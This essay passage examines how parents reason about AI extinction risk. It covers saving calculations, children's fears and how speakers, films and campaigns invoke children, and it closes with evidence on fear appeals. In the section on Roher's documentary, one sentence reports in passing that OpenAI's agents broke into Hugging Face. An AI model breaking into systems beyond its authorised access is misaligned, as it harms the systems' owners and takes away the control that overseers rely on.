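Their distress is understandable, but guilt seems misplaced for most of them. Like Black, most of them probably weren't thinking about superintelligence when they had their children. Wasserman argues that parents owe a child serious thought about the hardships it may face, but that duty would cover only hardships they could have foreseen. A parent who agrees with Wise that a few happy years are worth having has reason to be sad or angry about the danger, but not to regret the birth.

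### Saving for a retirement that may not come

Saving for retirement looks like a good test of whether people believe their own forecasts, because it costs money now and brings no benefit if everyone dies. Wong (2025) reports in the Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Nate Soares doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. In September 2026, Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quoted Soares calling the death of everyone on the planet "the most likely outcome." That phrase could describe a chance of 51% or 99%, and saving makes much more sense at 51%.

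Take a woman of 35 who expects to retire at 65 and die at 85 if there is no catastrophe. Suppose that she has no pension, earns no interest, and would gain as much from doubling her spending when she is poor as when she is rich. If p is the chance that the world survives until she retires, each of her 20 years of retirement counts only p times as much as one of her 30 working years. (For simplicity, the working years are certain.) The share of her pay that she should save is

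20p ÷ (30 + 20p).

Without any risk from AI, she should save 40%. A 10% risk lowers this to 37.5%, a 50% risk to 25% and a 90% risk to about 6%. Slemrod likewise found that Americans who feared nuclear war saved less. But under this formula, she should still save something unless the catastrophe is certain, because if she reached old age with nothing, she would badly need the first few dollars.

Most people would have some other income in old age, so saving nothing can make sense at a high enough risk. To find the level, consider one dollar saved at 35. If it earns 4% a year above inflation, it becomes $3.24 at 65. A 10% risk of extinction lowers the expected amount to $2.92 and a 50% risk lowers it to $1.62, which is still more than the dollar she gave up. Saving that dollar stops being worthwhile when

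(1 − q) × 3.24 × m × d = 1.

Here q is the risk of extinction before she retires, m is how many times as much an extra dollar would help her in retirement as now, and d is how much she cares about her well-being at 65 compared with her well-being today. The table gives the value of q above which she should save nothing, assuming that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half as much to spend.

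| Retirement income without any savings | She cares equally about all years | She counts each later year 3% less |
|---|---|---|
| Same as she spends now | 69% | 25% |
| Half of what she spends now | 85% | 63% |
| A tenth of what she spends now | 97% | 93% |

A 10% risk doesn't justify saving nothing in any of these cases. A 50% risk justifies it only if the person would be just as well off without savings and also cares less about later years. Someone who puts the risk at 95% could reasonably save nothing in every case but one. If that is roughly what Soares believes, his choice is consistent with his forecast. A person who puts the risk at 10% and pays into a pension is also consistent, and her saving isn't evidence that she is insincere about the risk.

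An employer's contribution makes saving more attractive. If the employer adds 50 cents to each dollar, the 69% in the table rises to 79%. Money she can withdraw early could also support her family if AI took her job at 45.

*Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026) reports Elon Musk's prediction that within a decade or two AI will create so much abundance that people won't need to save. Schrager also expects AI to make Americans richer, but doesn't think it can suspend the basic laws of economics. In the calculation behind the table, abundance for everyone has the same effect as extinction, since an extra dollar is useless in both. The table's percentages therefore apply to the combined chance of the two. Someone who expects extinction with a probability of 40% and abundance with a probability of 30% is just over the 69% threshold, although neither belief alone would justify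 saving nothing.

AI could also make savings more valuable. The parent who teaches repair skills wants to leave the children a nest egg, because people may be unable to improve their lives through effort once human labor loses its value. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* advises people in their thirties or younger to spend a dollar now rather than after 2050. A reader replied that $1,000 might grow to $1 million by 2040 and buy much better things, but admitted that capital might be worthless by then. Such growth is a weaker reason to save than it sounds, because someone whose savings had all grown a thousandfold would hardly notice an extra dollar. A nest egg would matter more if some families owned a great deal and the rest couldn't earn a living.

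Some people might save nothing even without AI. A commenter in *How much money should we be saving for retirement* argues that a person's distant future self is almost someone else, so saving for that self is like paying for a stranger's retirement. In the top row of the table, a woman would save nothing at any level of risk if she cared less than about 31% as much about her life at 65 as about her life now. But people often save for others, and a parent who reaches 65 with no money may have to rely on her children.

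### What to tell children

When Wise wrote her essay, she and her husband told their children "not a lot" about AI. One daughter became interested in extinction after learning about the dinosaurs and used to check the window for approaching asteroids. But the children couldn't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic, and they worried more about climate change and pandas because they heard about those outside the family.

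By September 2026, many children had also heard about AI outside the family. The Hindustan Times describes teenagers in Texas who brought up a "Matrix world" over dinner, a reference to the film in which machines have enslaved humanity.

That month Bernard and McNall, in *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, advised adults to ask what a child has heard and which part is bothering them before offering reassurance. They say the real fear is often smaller and more specific than the news, and that a child who hears "don't worry about it" learns not to bring the worry to that adult again. They recommend giving a simple, age-appropriate answer and leaving the conversation open.

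The advice is sensible, but Bernard and McNall cite no studies, and McNall founded a company that provides character education programs to schools. One of their sample answers is also risky because it tells the child that some of the smartest people are worried and are therefore slowing down and adding safety checks. A child who later learns that the companies have sped up again may trust the next answer less. A safer answer would be that many people are working on the problem, that nobody knows for certain what will happen, and that the family will have dinner as usual.

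Adults can also do harm by saying too much. The columnist in The American Conservative remembers teachers who described parents dying in front of their children and said that Soviet missiles were accurate enough to hit the principal's car. He thought it would be a miracle if he lived to be ten.

### Children and the bomb

From the early 1960s onward, researchers studied how children felt about nuclear war. The psychologist Sibylle Escalona asked several hundred children and teenagers how the world might be different in ten years. She didn't mention war, but about 70% of them brought up nuclear weapons or a destructive war.

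The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires to more than 1,000 American students between 1978 and 1980, and published the results in a 1982 report for the American Psychiatric Association. Many of the students were afraid of nuclear war, and some said the threat affected how they thought about marriage and the future. Beardslee and Mack acknowledged that their sample wasn't representative. In Monitoring the Future, a national survey of high school seniors with a much more representative sample, the share who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in 1976 to about 30% in 1982.

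Critics thought researchers had exaggerated the fear. In their 1985 essay *Terrorizing Children*, Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn attacked the studies' methods and accused activists and teachers of frightening children. The child psychiatrist Robert Coles, who interviewed children at length, found the fear mostly in well-off families whose parents were politically active. Poorer children tended to have more immediate worries.

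The objection that researchers asked leading questions doesn't apply to Escalona, who let children raise the subject themselves. But a child who mentions the bomb when asked about the future may not worry about it much. Even the national survey found that most seniors did not worry often. The early studies give good evidence that many children knew about the danger and mentioned it unprompted, but much weaker evidence that it harmed them.

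Kari Poikolainen and colleagues later followed Finnish teenagers for five years and found that those who were often afraid of nuclear war had a higher risk of common mental disorders as young adults. The fear may have contributed to the disorders, or it may have been an early sign of anxiety in teenagers who would otherwise have worried about something else.

Children hear about the subject even when their parents don't discuss it, so this history supports asking them what they have heard and letting their answers determine how much to say. None of these researchers tested whether children feel better after such a conversation.

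### Useful worry and harmful worry

Fear can be useful when it leads to a decision. A worried parent might work out how much to save, plan a trip with the children, or lobby Congress, as one mother did in September 2026. Once the parent has decided, reading forums for another hour at night is unlikely to help and may make them sleep worse.

How much people fear AI is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, that people tolerate familiar dangers and fear new ones. AI is poorly understood and seems to be outside people's control, so it would frighten many people even if the risk were small. The risk may still be large, but parents have reason to base their plans on an estimate of its probability rather than on how frightened they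 feel on a given day.

Clinicians diagnose generalized anxiety disorder when someone worries excessively on most days for at least six months, can't easily control the worry, and has symptoms such as poor sleep or trouble concentrating that cause real distress or disrupt daily life. It is hard to judge whether a parent's worry about AI is excessive when experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand, but easier to tell whether the parent can still work, sleep and enjoy the children.

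For children, some of the best evidence concerns how parents respond to anxiety. Eli Lebowitz and colleagues (2020) compared two treatments for 124 children with anxiety disorders. In one, the children had cognitive behavioral therapy. In the other, therapists saw only the parents and taught them to show confidence in the child and to cut back on habits that feed anxiety, such as repeatedly answering the same fearful question. Both worked about equally well. So keeping the conversation open, as Bernard and McNall advise, shouldn't mean discussing extinction every bedtime. A parent can answer a new question fully and respond to the tenth repetition with a hug and a reminder that they have already talked about it.

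The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala (2012) asked 293 twelve-year-olds how they coped with climate change. Children who focused on what they could do were more engaged but also tended to feel worse in daily life. Those who found reasons for hope, such as trusting that scientists and others were working on the problem, tended to feel better without being less engaged. The survey can't show that hope caused the difference, since cheerful children may find it easier to be hopeful. But it suggests that children shouldn't be left thinking that preventing a catastrophe is up to them.

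These studies were about other fears, and AI may be different because children use it for homework. But a parent who can't sleep for weeks doesn't need to decide whether AI is different, or lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, before seeing a doctor, because treatment can help someone live with a danger whether or not they are right about its size.

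## How speakers, films and campaigns use children in warnings about AI

Some parents take their worries about AI to Congress, joining researchers and campaigners who were already describing the danger in terms of children, often children in their own families. Speakers differ in whose child they have in mind, how likely they say the catastrophe is, and what they want the audience to do. Many do not say how likely it is, and some do not ask the audience to do anything.

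### A lost tooth and some toy blocks

The best-known early example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's article for Time in March 2023, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down." He was answering that month's open letter calling for a six-month pause, which he thought was far too little. He quotes an email in which his partner, whose daughter had just lost a tooth, connects this milestone with the test scores of OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, and says that it is all going too fast. He then writes of the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she won't get a chance to grow up.

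A milk tooth falls out because an adult tooth is coming, which makes the detail painful. It isn't evidence of the size of the risk, since the passage would be just as moving if Yudkowsky were wrong, but he doesn't offer it as evidence. He gives his reasons for expecting extinction earlier in the article and uses the tooth to explain why he has lost patience with half measures. He says that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on earth will die.

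He wants an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and he wants governments to be willing to bomb data centers that break it. Only states can do these things, so a parent who believed the article would have found little in it to act on.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, began his April 2025 TED talk with a story about his son, who at three or four sounded out the letters on toy blocks until he reached "papa." Bengio uses the boy's delight to show what people could lose to AI systems with goals of their own, including the pleasure of learning to do things and of deciding what to do next. Unlike Yudkowsky's example, which is only about death, Bengio's covers futures in which people survive without control.

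Bengio bases his argument on caution, not on an estimate of the probability of doom. He wants researchers to build AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Two months later he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, so he was partly describing his own project. He has said in interviews that he began to take the danger seriously in 2023, when he thought about his young grandson and wasn't sure the boy would have a life in twenty years.

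Hinton sounded more reluctant in a 2025 interview for the podcast The Diary of a CEO. He said that at 77 he would be gone soon, but that he didn't like to think about what could happen to his children, his nieces and nephews, and their children. He gave no number and asked nothing of listeners. Since he regards his own estimate of the risk as a gut feeling, saying that he worries was probably the most accurate thing he could do.

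At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton suggested that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. In this comparison, humanity is the baby. The idea is hopeful, but nobody knows how to train an AI to care about people the way evolution, over millions of years, made mothers care about their babies. Babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, which people looked after by a superintelligence might never do.

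### From future generations to people now living

People who worried about extinction used to talk less about children and more about the distant future. Longtermists, who think improving the long-term future is among the most important things anyone can do, count everyone who might ever live. If a trillion people could live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average. Many listeners find calculations like this cold, or suspect a trick.

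In his April 2022 essay "Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk," Scott Alexander argued that people who warn about AI rarely need to mention descendants. He told readers under about 50 that AI might kill them and everyone they knew, and stressed that he didn't mean their remote descendants or even their children. Even a 1% risk of killing the eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which supports his argument.

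Alexander accepted that longtermists and people who count only present lives can reach different conclusions, but he thought this seldom mattered in practice. It would matter for a shelter that could save only a few thousand people. Longtermists would value it enormously because the survivors could repopulate the earth, while people who count only present lives would think it nearly worthless.

His approach is closer to how most people judged a catastrophe in the experiments by Schubert and colleagues. It also became easier to use as timelines grew shorter, because the children superintelligence might kill if it arrived by 2030 are already at school, while most of those it might kill in fifty years don't exist yet.

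Speakers who appeal to parents bring back the children whom Alexander set aside. A mother who hears that AI may kill her daughter has the same kind of reason to fear AI as she would have to fear a deadly virus. The warning leaves out the prospect that nobody would come afterward, which Scheffler thinks people would mind very much. She may not need to hear that. But to judge whether AI should worry her more than other things that can kill a child, she needs to know how likely AI is to do so, and that is the part speakers most often omit.

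### A film about a father-to-be

Daniel Roher built a documentary around this kind of appeal, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which he directed with Charlie Tyrell and which came out in March 2026. According to *I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?* (Ostrovsky, 2026), Roher began work in 2023, around the time he and his wife, Caroline, learned they were having their first child. He had thought it almost impossible to cover AI in 90 minutes until the pregnancy gave him a story. He told a panel at the Sundance Film Festival, "People can relate to babies. People love babies!"

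In one scene, Roher tells Tristan Harris that he has a baby on the way and asks whether they are doomed. Harris, whose 2023 talk about AI inspired the film, looks shaken and answers that it isn't good news.

Roher also asks the people he interviews whether they would have a child today, given the state of AI. Zvi, in *Movie Review*, describes this as his first question. It helps get past slogans because people have to say what they would do, not just what they predict. But their answers depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they think a short life is worth having, and whether they wanted a child anyway. Caroline was already pregnant, so Roher was asking for reassurance more than advice.

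Business Insider published several of the answers on 30 March. DigitalToday reporter Lee summarized them, and Briefly's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts* quotes some of the original wording. The table combines these accounts with Zvi's.

| Who | Would they have a child now? |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Not in this timeline |
| Many others who fear extinction | No, or not until people have dealt with AI, but they don't try to dissuade anyone else |
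| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | There is too much uncertainty, so people should do what they were going to do |
| Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic | Yes, it's a great time, and she will probably have another |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Yes, parenthood is exciting and overwhelming, and he isn't very worried about a child growing up with AI |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | Yes, having children is a wonderful idea |
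| Technology optimists | Yes, there has never been a better time to have a child or to be one |

Lee also quotes Altman saying that our children will never be smarter than AI. The quote may not come from the film, because VnExpress' *How tech titans raise their children in the digital age* traces a very similar remark to the first episode of OpenAI's podcast in June 2025. Altman's son was born in February 2025, and in the film Altman is staying up at night reading books about raising a child, so he probably gave the interview before the birth or soon after it. That would put the interview at least a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

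### What the executives' answers are worth

An executive who told the world not to have children because of his own product would alarm his customers, his staff and his investors. A "yes" is therefore close to what he would say whatever he believed. Suppose that an executive who thinks the risk is small would say yes 95% of the time, and one who thinks it is large would still say yes 80% of the time. (Both numbers are invented.) If a viewer starts out thinking the two equally likely, a "yes" should raise the chance that the executive thinks the risk is small from 50% to

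0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%.

The executives' actions are better evidence than their statements. Altman has a son, and Daniela Amodei expects to have another child. But having a child doesn't show that a parent thinks the risk is low. Zvi takes the risk of extinction very seriously and still sides with the optimists about having children, because he thinks children are far better off with whatever time they get than not existing. The executives are also rich enough that their children won't need jobs, so a couple mainly worried about work can't learn much from their confidence.

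Dario Amodei's answer is a little more informative than the others because it helped his company the least. He reportedly admitted that it wasn't satisfying, and I agree, since couples who ask the question usually don't know what they were going to do. Still, it fits his own numbers fairly well. If his whole 10–25% risk fell in a child's first ten years and always meant death, the child's life expectancy would be about 61 to 72 years. Someone who agrees with Zvi or with Julia Wise would have the child at either figure.

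The people who say no have interests too. Yudkowsky has co-written a book on the subject, and Harris co-founded a nonprofit that campaigns about technology. Staying childless would be good evidence of sincerity in someone who wanted a family, because it would be a sacrifice, but viewers can't tell from one sentence how much Yudkowsky wanted children.

In a widely repeated line from the film, usually credited to Harris, the speaker describes people who work on AI risk and don't expect their children to make it to high school. The speaker gives no names, no probability and no ages for the children. American students start high school at about 14, so for the parent of a four-year-old, "don't expect" implies a risk of more than 50% over ten years, or at least 6.7% a year. A 10% risk over the same decade, which is roughly Hubinger's estimate, implies an annual risk less than a sixth as high. Some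 researchers are that pessimistic, but a viewer could easily take the line for the usual opinion in the field.

### How the film ends and what reviewers thought

Roher interviews the most frightened people first. Jeffrey Ladish explains that an AI wouldn't have to hate people to kill them, any more than road builders hate the ants whose nest is in the way. Roher panics and openly asks whether he can find some way to be an optimist. He then interviews optimists, whose main argument, by Zvi's account, is that technology has been good for people so far. A third group, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, describes harms such as deepfakes and inequality.

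After that, Roher interviews Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Elon Musk agreed to take part but got too busy, and Mark Zuckerberg declined. Near the end, Roher seems ready to finish on a hopeful montage of babies, but he instead urges viewers to call their members of Congress and press for an international treaty. He was right to continue, because ending on the babies would have let the audience leave comforted. Ordinary viewers can also do what he asks, although a phone call is a small response to the threat of everyone dying.

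Ostrovsky thinks the personal story is an effective strategy and finds the film most powerful where it combines Roher's feelings with his conversations with researchers. Zvi calls the film brilliant and thinks it works because Roher's fear is real. People on opposite sides of the argument recommended it, including Krueger and the accelerationist who calls himself Beff Jezos. That suggests Roher treated both sides fairly, though it may also mean each side saw mainly what it wanted to see.

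Both reviewers found faults:

- Ostrovsky complains that the executives mostly recite talking points. The producer, Ted Tremper, says this was deliberate, to show that even the people at the top have no plan.
- Ostrovsky also finds the casting a little disconcerting. The people predicting doom include one of the field's founders and the chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, while a physicist who became famous on Twitter and the founder of LinkedIn speak for the optimists.
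- People who think AI is overhyped appear mostly as a footnote, and some of them objected.
- Zvi would have put less emphasis on weapons and physical destruction. He also thinks the film needed a better argument for why giving everyone powerful AI would end in disaster.

The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that there are better arguments against expecting extinction than the ones the film's optimists made. This is a serious gap in a film about whether to have a child, because a couple watching it would hear careful reasons to be afraid and then listen to cheerful optimists who offer hardly any argument against those fears.

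### Parents in Washington

Molly Kinder, who stopped in the street when she read the warnings in September, had already studied AI's effect on jobs while at the Brookings Institution. Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* describes how she left to work on what she calls the "messy middle." But she told Shammas, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother." She cleared her schedule that morning to write a long series of posts about her fears. As CNN described them, the posts didn't promote a bill or protest.

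Her expertise is in employment, not extinction, and when she speaks as a mother she claims no special knowledge of how likely extinction is. Her reaction shows how the warnings can affect a well-informed parent, but it isn't evidence that the warnings are true.

A therapist from North Carolina traveled to Washington with PauseAI US, a group that wants to stop the development of the most advanced AI, according to a CNN report published in Bulgarian by Vesti.bg. She met staff for her members of Congress, held up a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter and asked what they were doing about the threat. She ended every meeting in tears. She believes that if nobody stops AI and it gets beyond human control, nothing she wanted for her daughter will happen. She gave no probability for this.

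Of these appeals, hers came closest to asking for something the listener could do. Congressional staff can't halt AI worldwide, but they can tell the members of Congress they work for that a constituent cried in the office, and those members can propose a law.

Krueger told CNN that parents' wish to protect their children is one of the most powerful forces in the world, and that if he were a father, he would be outraged at companies that so plainly gambled with his child's life. This appeals to anger as well as fear, and directs the anger at the companies. Krueger sees the contest as one between people hurrying to build a dangerous technology and people hurrying to stop them, rather than between the United States and China. Once the wider public began talking about extinction, he felt more hopeful than he could remember.

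Krueger may be right about the strength of the feeling, but it doesn't always lead parents to support a pause. The father of a girl with an incurable disease might want the fastest possible progress, since a superintelligence could find a cure. If he thought the extinction risk was 10% and his daughter would certainly die without a cure, his love for her would be a reason to oppose a pause.

### Conservative families

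Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, a married couple who have long worked in Republican politics, are trying to bring conservative parents into the campaign on AI risk. Brendan helped build the Tea Party movement and ran Senator John Cornyn's campaign, and Randan worked under Betsy DeVos, a former education secretary. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, an interview with Shapira, they described their work with Republicans, parents and faith leaders. Shapira doubted that modest bills and protests against data centers would bring results in time. The Steinhausers replied that these efforts build a coalition that could later regulate superintelligence.

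Campaigns that warn conservatives about AI have to persuade people whose president disagrees. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* reports that Trump called the risk from AI a "HOAX" and that his allies answer most criticism by saying America must beat China. The article also argues that AI threatens the values and way of life that conservatives want to conserve. A parent can accept this argument without taking a view on extinction. Brendan Steinhauser thinks technology companies can't easily buy public opinion, because Americans don't trust them.

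In *How do I tell my kids about AI?*, the writer and neuroscientist Hoel makes an appeal of this broader kind. He attended the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke, and told The New Yorker that he wants "a world where my kids are able to matter." His children are aged five, three and three months. The eldest reads on his own and draws all the time, and Hoel is sad that machines can already outdo people at many of the things his children are just learning to do. He wants more for them than survival, since all three could live to 90 in good health and still not matter in the way he hopes. His argument doesn't depend on an estimate of p(doom), because the loss he describes has already begun.

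### Parents who have already lost a child

Other parents were campaigning against technology companies long before Coxon resigned. *'Big Tech or families?'* (Duffy, 2026) reports that about 60 of them gathered at the Capitol in April 2026 with 150 roses representing children who they say died because of online harms. Most of the parents blamed social media, but some blamed chatbots. *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* (Kang) describes how the two groups joined forces. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide after months of compulsive conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. Garcia and other parents later settled a lawsuit with the company and Google.

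These parents can name a child, a product, a company and a bill they want Congress to pass. Their case doesn't depend on estimating the chance that their child will die. Yet federal bills have stalled repeatedly, and Ava Smithing, a 25-year-old advocate, compared the work to throwing your body against a brick wall. The parents have done better in court. In March, one jury found Meta liable for enabling child sexual abuse on its platforms, and another found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting and harming a young woman. The companies say they will appeal. People who campaign against extinction would struggle to bring similar lawsuits, because nobody has yet suffered the harm they fear.

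Julie Scelfo's group, Mothers Against Media Addiction, focuses on how technology affects children's education and mental health. She told CNN that getting control of the harms happening now is also the way to protect future generations.

### Whether the appeal is manipulative

The journalist Taylor Lorenz regards people who predict doom from AI as a quasi-religious movement that is very good at gathering money and power, according to Wisdom of Crowds' *Taylor Lorenz is no AI doomer*. If she is right, talk of children could be one way they gather both. The literary theorist Lee Edelman argued more generally in *No Future* (2004) that politicians invoke the figure of the Child because no one can take the other side. An aide facing a mother in tears is in roughly that position, because he can't easily ask how she arrived at her estimate.

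But fear isn't a sign of manipulation if there is something to be afraid of. The philosopher Robert Noggle suggests that a manipulator tries to give other people beliefs or feelings that he doesn't think are appropriate. By that standard, a terrified mother who wants an aide to share her terror isn't manipulating him. An executive would be manipulating his audience if he thought the danger was negligible and spoke about his children to make his product sound powerful. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi points out that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, which would be strange if the warnings were marketing.

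A sincere speaker can still lead someone to a belief they have no good reason to hold, so it also matters whether the speaker gives reasons that listeners can examine once they have calmed down. Yudkowsky gives reasons that a reader can reject, and Roher at least told everyone why there was a baby in his film. A photograph contains no argument, so someone who holds up a picture of her daughter should be ready to explain why she thinks her daughter is in danger.

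The children used in these warnings also have interests of their own. A 16-year-old can say whether she wants strangers in Congress to see her picture, but Roher's son became the emotional center of a documentary before he was born and had no choice about it. If the world carries on as usual, he will have to live with that role.

### Whether it makes the danger sound certain

According to Vesti.bg, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told reporters that scientific claims must be open to refutation or they come to resemble religious arguments. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that AI is "very far away" from such a disaster and that he worries much more about an escaped virus. Talk of children tends to hide these disagreements. Anyone who holds Hubinger's estimate and says "My daughter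 won't grow up" is misleading people, because that estimate implies a 90% chance that she will.

Some speakers, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, are close to certain and can't honestly claim to have doubts. Others can give a warning without being certain, just as parents put their children in car seats without expecting a crash. A mother who shares Hubinger's estimate can say, "I think there is about one chance in ten that AI will kill my ten-year-old before she turns 20." This is still alarming to hear, but her listeners would learn whose child she means, how likely she thinks it is and by when, and they could compare her number with other people's.

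Overstatement can also make later warnings harder to believe. The columnist in The American Conservative whose teachers frightened him with Soviet missiles came to distrust apocalyptic talk. In September he asked a chatbot how AI could cause human extinction and found a few of its ideas "scarily plausible," but he had to get past the memory of his teachers before he could take the question seriously.

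### People without children

A campaigner who says "as parents, we must act" implies that people without children have less to lose. They might reasonably resent this, and in American politics it can sound like an insult. JD Vance, now the vice president, complained in 2021 about childless leaders who, he said, had no direct stake in the country's future. The implication is also wrong, because an AI that killed everyone would kill people without children too.

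People who speak as parents can answer that they are only describing their own worst fear and that nobody else has to share it. That is a fair answer from a mother talking about her daughter, but less so from an organization that addresses the public mainly as parents. Alexander's and Hinton's versions leave no one out. Hinton worries about nieces, nephews and younger friends, and almost everyone has someone like that. If Scheffler is right that people without children need a human future just as much, a teacher could speak for her pupils as naturally as a father speaks for his son.

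Some of the most prominent people in the campaign, including Krueger, have no children. It would be odd for them to build a movement that treated them as outsiders.

### Whether it draws attention away from present harms

Critics quoted in Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* say that talk of extinction can distract people from problems such as scams, disinformation and lost privacy. This worry is stronger when the warnings involve children, because campaigns about extinction and campaigns about chatbot safety both want the same politicians to picture children being harmed. A senator who has just heard that AI may kill every child could find age checks for chatbots rather trivial, and a parent whose child died after using a chatbot would have good reason to be angry about that.

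There is little sign so far in the legislatures that concern about AI's harm to children is driving out concern about catastrophic risk. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) reports that lawmakers in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care since 2025. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously for the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Its sponsors, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also wrote the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the government test advanced AI for catastrophic dangers, so at least these two senators are concerned about both problems.

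But most of that happened before September, when extinction had much less of the public's attention. The pollster David Shor found that the importance of AI to voters then rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. The new attention might help both causes, since a voter frightened of AI for any reason may support a bill on chatbots. But a parent with twenty minutes in a senator's office may have to choose which danger to talk about.

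## Whether appeals to fear and family persuade

A mother who shows a congressional aide a photograph of her daughter may want him to believe that AI is dangerous, to support a law, or to argue for one himself. Psychologists have tested frightening messages about disease and climate change for decades, and researchers have begun to test messages about AI. People who change their beliefs after such a message often don't change their behavior, and few of the tests show whether mentioning a child makes a message more persuasive.

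### How fear leads to action or denial

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people think or do by describing a threat. The best-known account of when such messages work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people who hear about a threat first judge how bad it would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems minor or unlikely, they lose interest. Otherwise, they become afraid and consider efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would reduce the threat and whether they can take it.

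People who believe they can protect themselves try to control the danger. A smoker who fears cancer and thinks he can quit, for example, will probably try. People who don't believe they can protect themselves try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. The model predicts that a more frightening message will work less well on these people.

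Suppose a campaign writes to the parents of ten-year-olds: "Some of the people building AI think there is more than a 10% chance that it will kill everyone in the next ten years, including your daughter." The threat is extreme, but the parents can do nothing about it. The model predicts that many will stop reading or tell themselves that the companies are exaggerating to sell shares.

A second version of the letter adds: "Two senators have written a bill that would make the government test advanced AI for catastrophic dangers. Please call your own senators at the number below. It takes three minutes." Almost any parent can make the call, but if parents doubt that it will do any good, the model predicts that the second letter will do little better than the first. Fiske found the same doubt among Americans who feared nuclear war and did nothing about it.

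Some people who reject a warning have looked at the evidence and found it weak, so campaigners shouldn't assume that everyone who rejects one is in denial. Comparing parents' responses to the two letters would help to tell these groups apart. If parents give a higher probability of catastrophe when the letter offers them something to do, some of the doubt about the first letter was probably defensive, because adding a phone number doesn't add any evidence about AI.

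### The evidence on fear appeals

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review of fear appeals, found that they usually work. It combined 248 samples from 127 papers, mostly on health. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who got the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, when they asked for a single action rather than a repeated one, and when more of the audience were women. The review found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

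Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok were much stricter in choosing studies for *Threatening communication* (2013), using only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and then measured what people did. In the six studies that qualified, a stronger threat changed behavior (by 0.31 standard deviations) only when efficacy was high, and greater efficacy changed it (by 0.71) only when the threat was high.

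Both reviews were peer-reviewed, and they disagree less than they seem to. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted changes in attitudes and intentions, which are easier to produce than changes in behavior. The stricter review tests Witte's mechanism more directly, but it covers only six studies. Together, the reviews give good evidence that fear works better when people have something effective to do, but little support for the prediction that fear without efficacy makes people behave worse. A warning that gives parents nothing effective to do is therefore more likely to leave their behavior unchanged than to make it worse, although it may still worry them.

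### Letters to children and thoughts of being remembered

Climate researchers have tested appeals to future generations alongside appeals to fear. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed study, compared eleven short interventions among 59,440 participants in 63 countries. In one, people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation. Another used gloomy facts about the climate to try to arouse negative emotions. The table shows which intervention worked best for each outcome.

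| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing to a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | Arousing negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Effort on a tedious task that paid for tree planting | None | None |

Gloomy messages made people much more willing to share information, which takes a second or two. Writing the letter only slightly raised support for policies. Neither led people to work harder at the tedious task, and several of the eleven interventions reduced the number of trees planted, perhaps partly because the interventions had already used up some of people's time and patience. The small benefits in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* were also largely limited to people who weren't already skeptical about climate change.

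If AI is similar, a frightening post may spread widely but lead few people to call Congress. The letter is the closest thing in this research to a family appeal, but it also involves writing, reflecting and thinking decades ahead, so its effect can't be credited to the child alone.

A legacy appeal asks people to act for later generations or to shape how they will be remembered. Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber tested one in a peer-reviewed study published in 2015. They asked some participants to write about how they wanted to be remembered, then gave everyone a chance to donate to an environmental charity. Those who had written about their legacy donated more and expressed stronger belief in climate change and stronger intentions to act.

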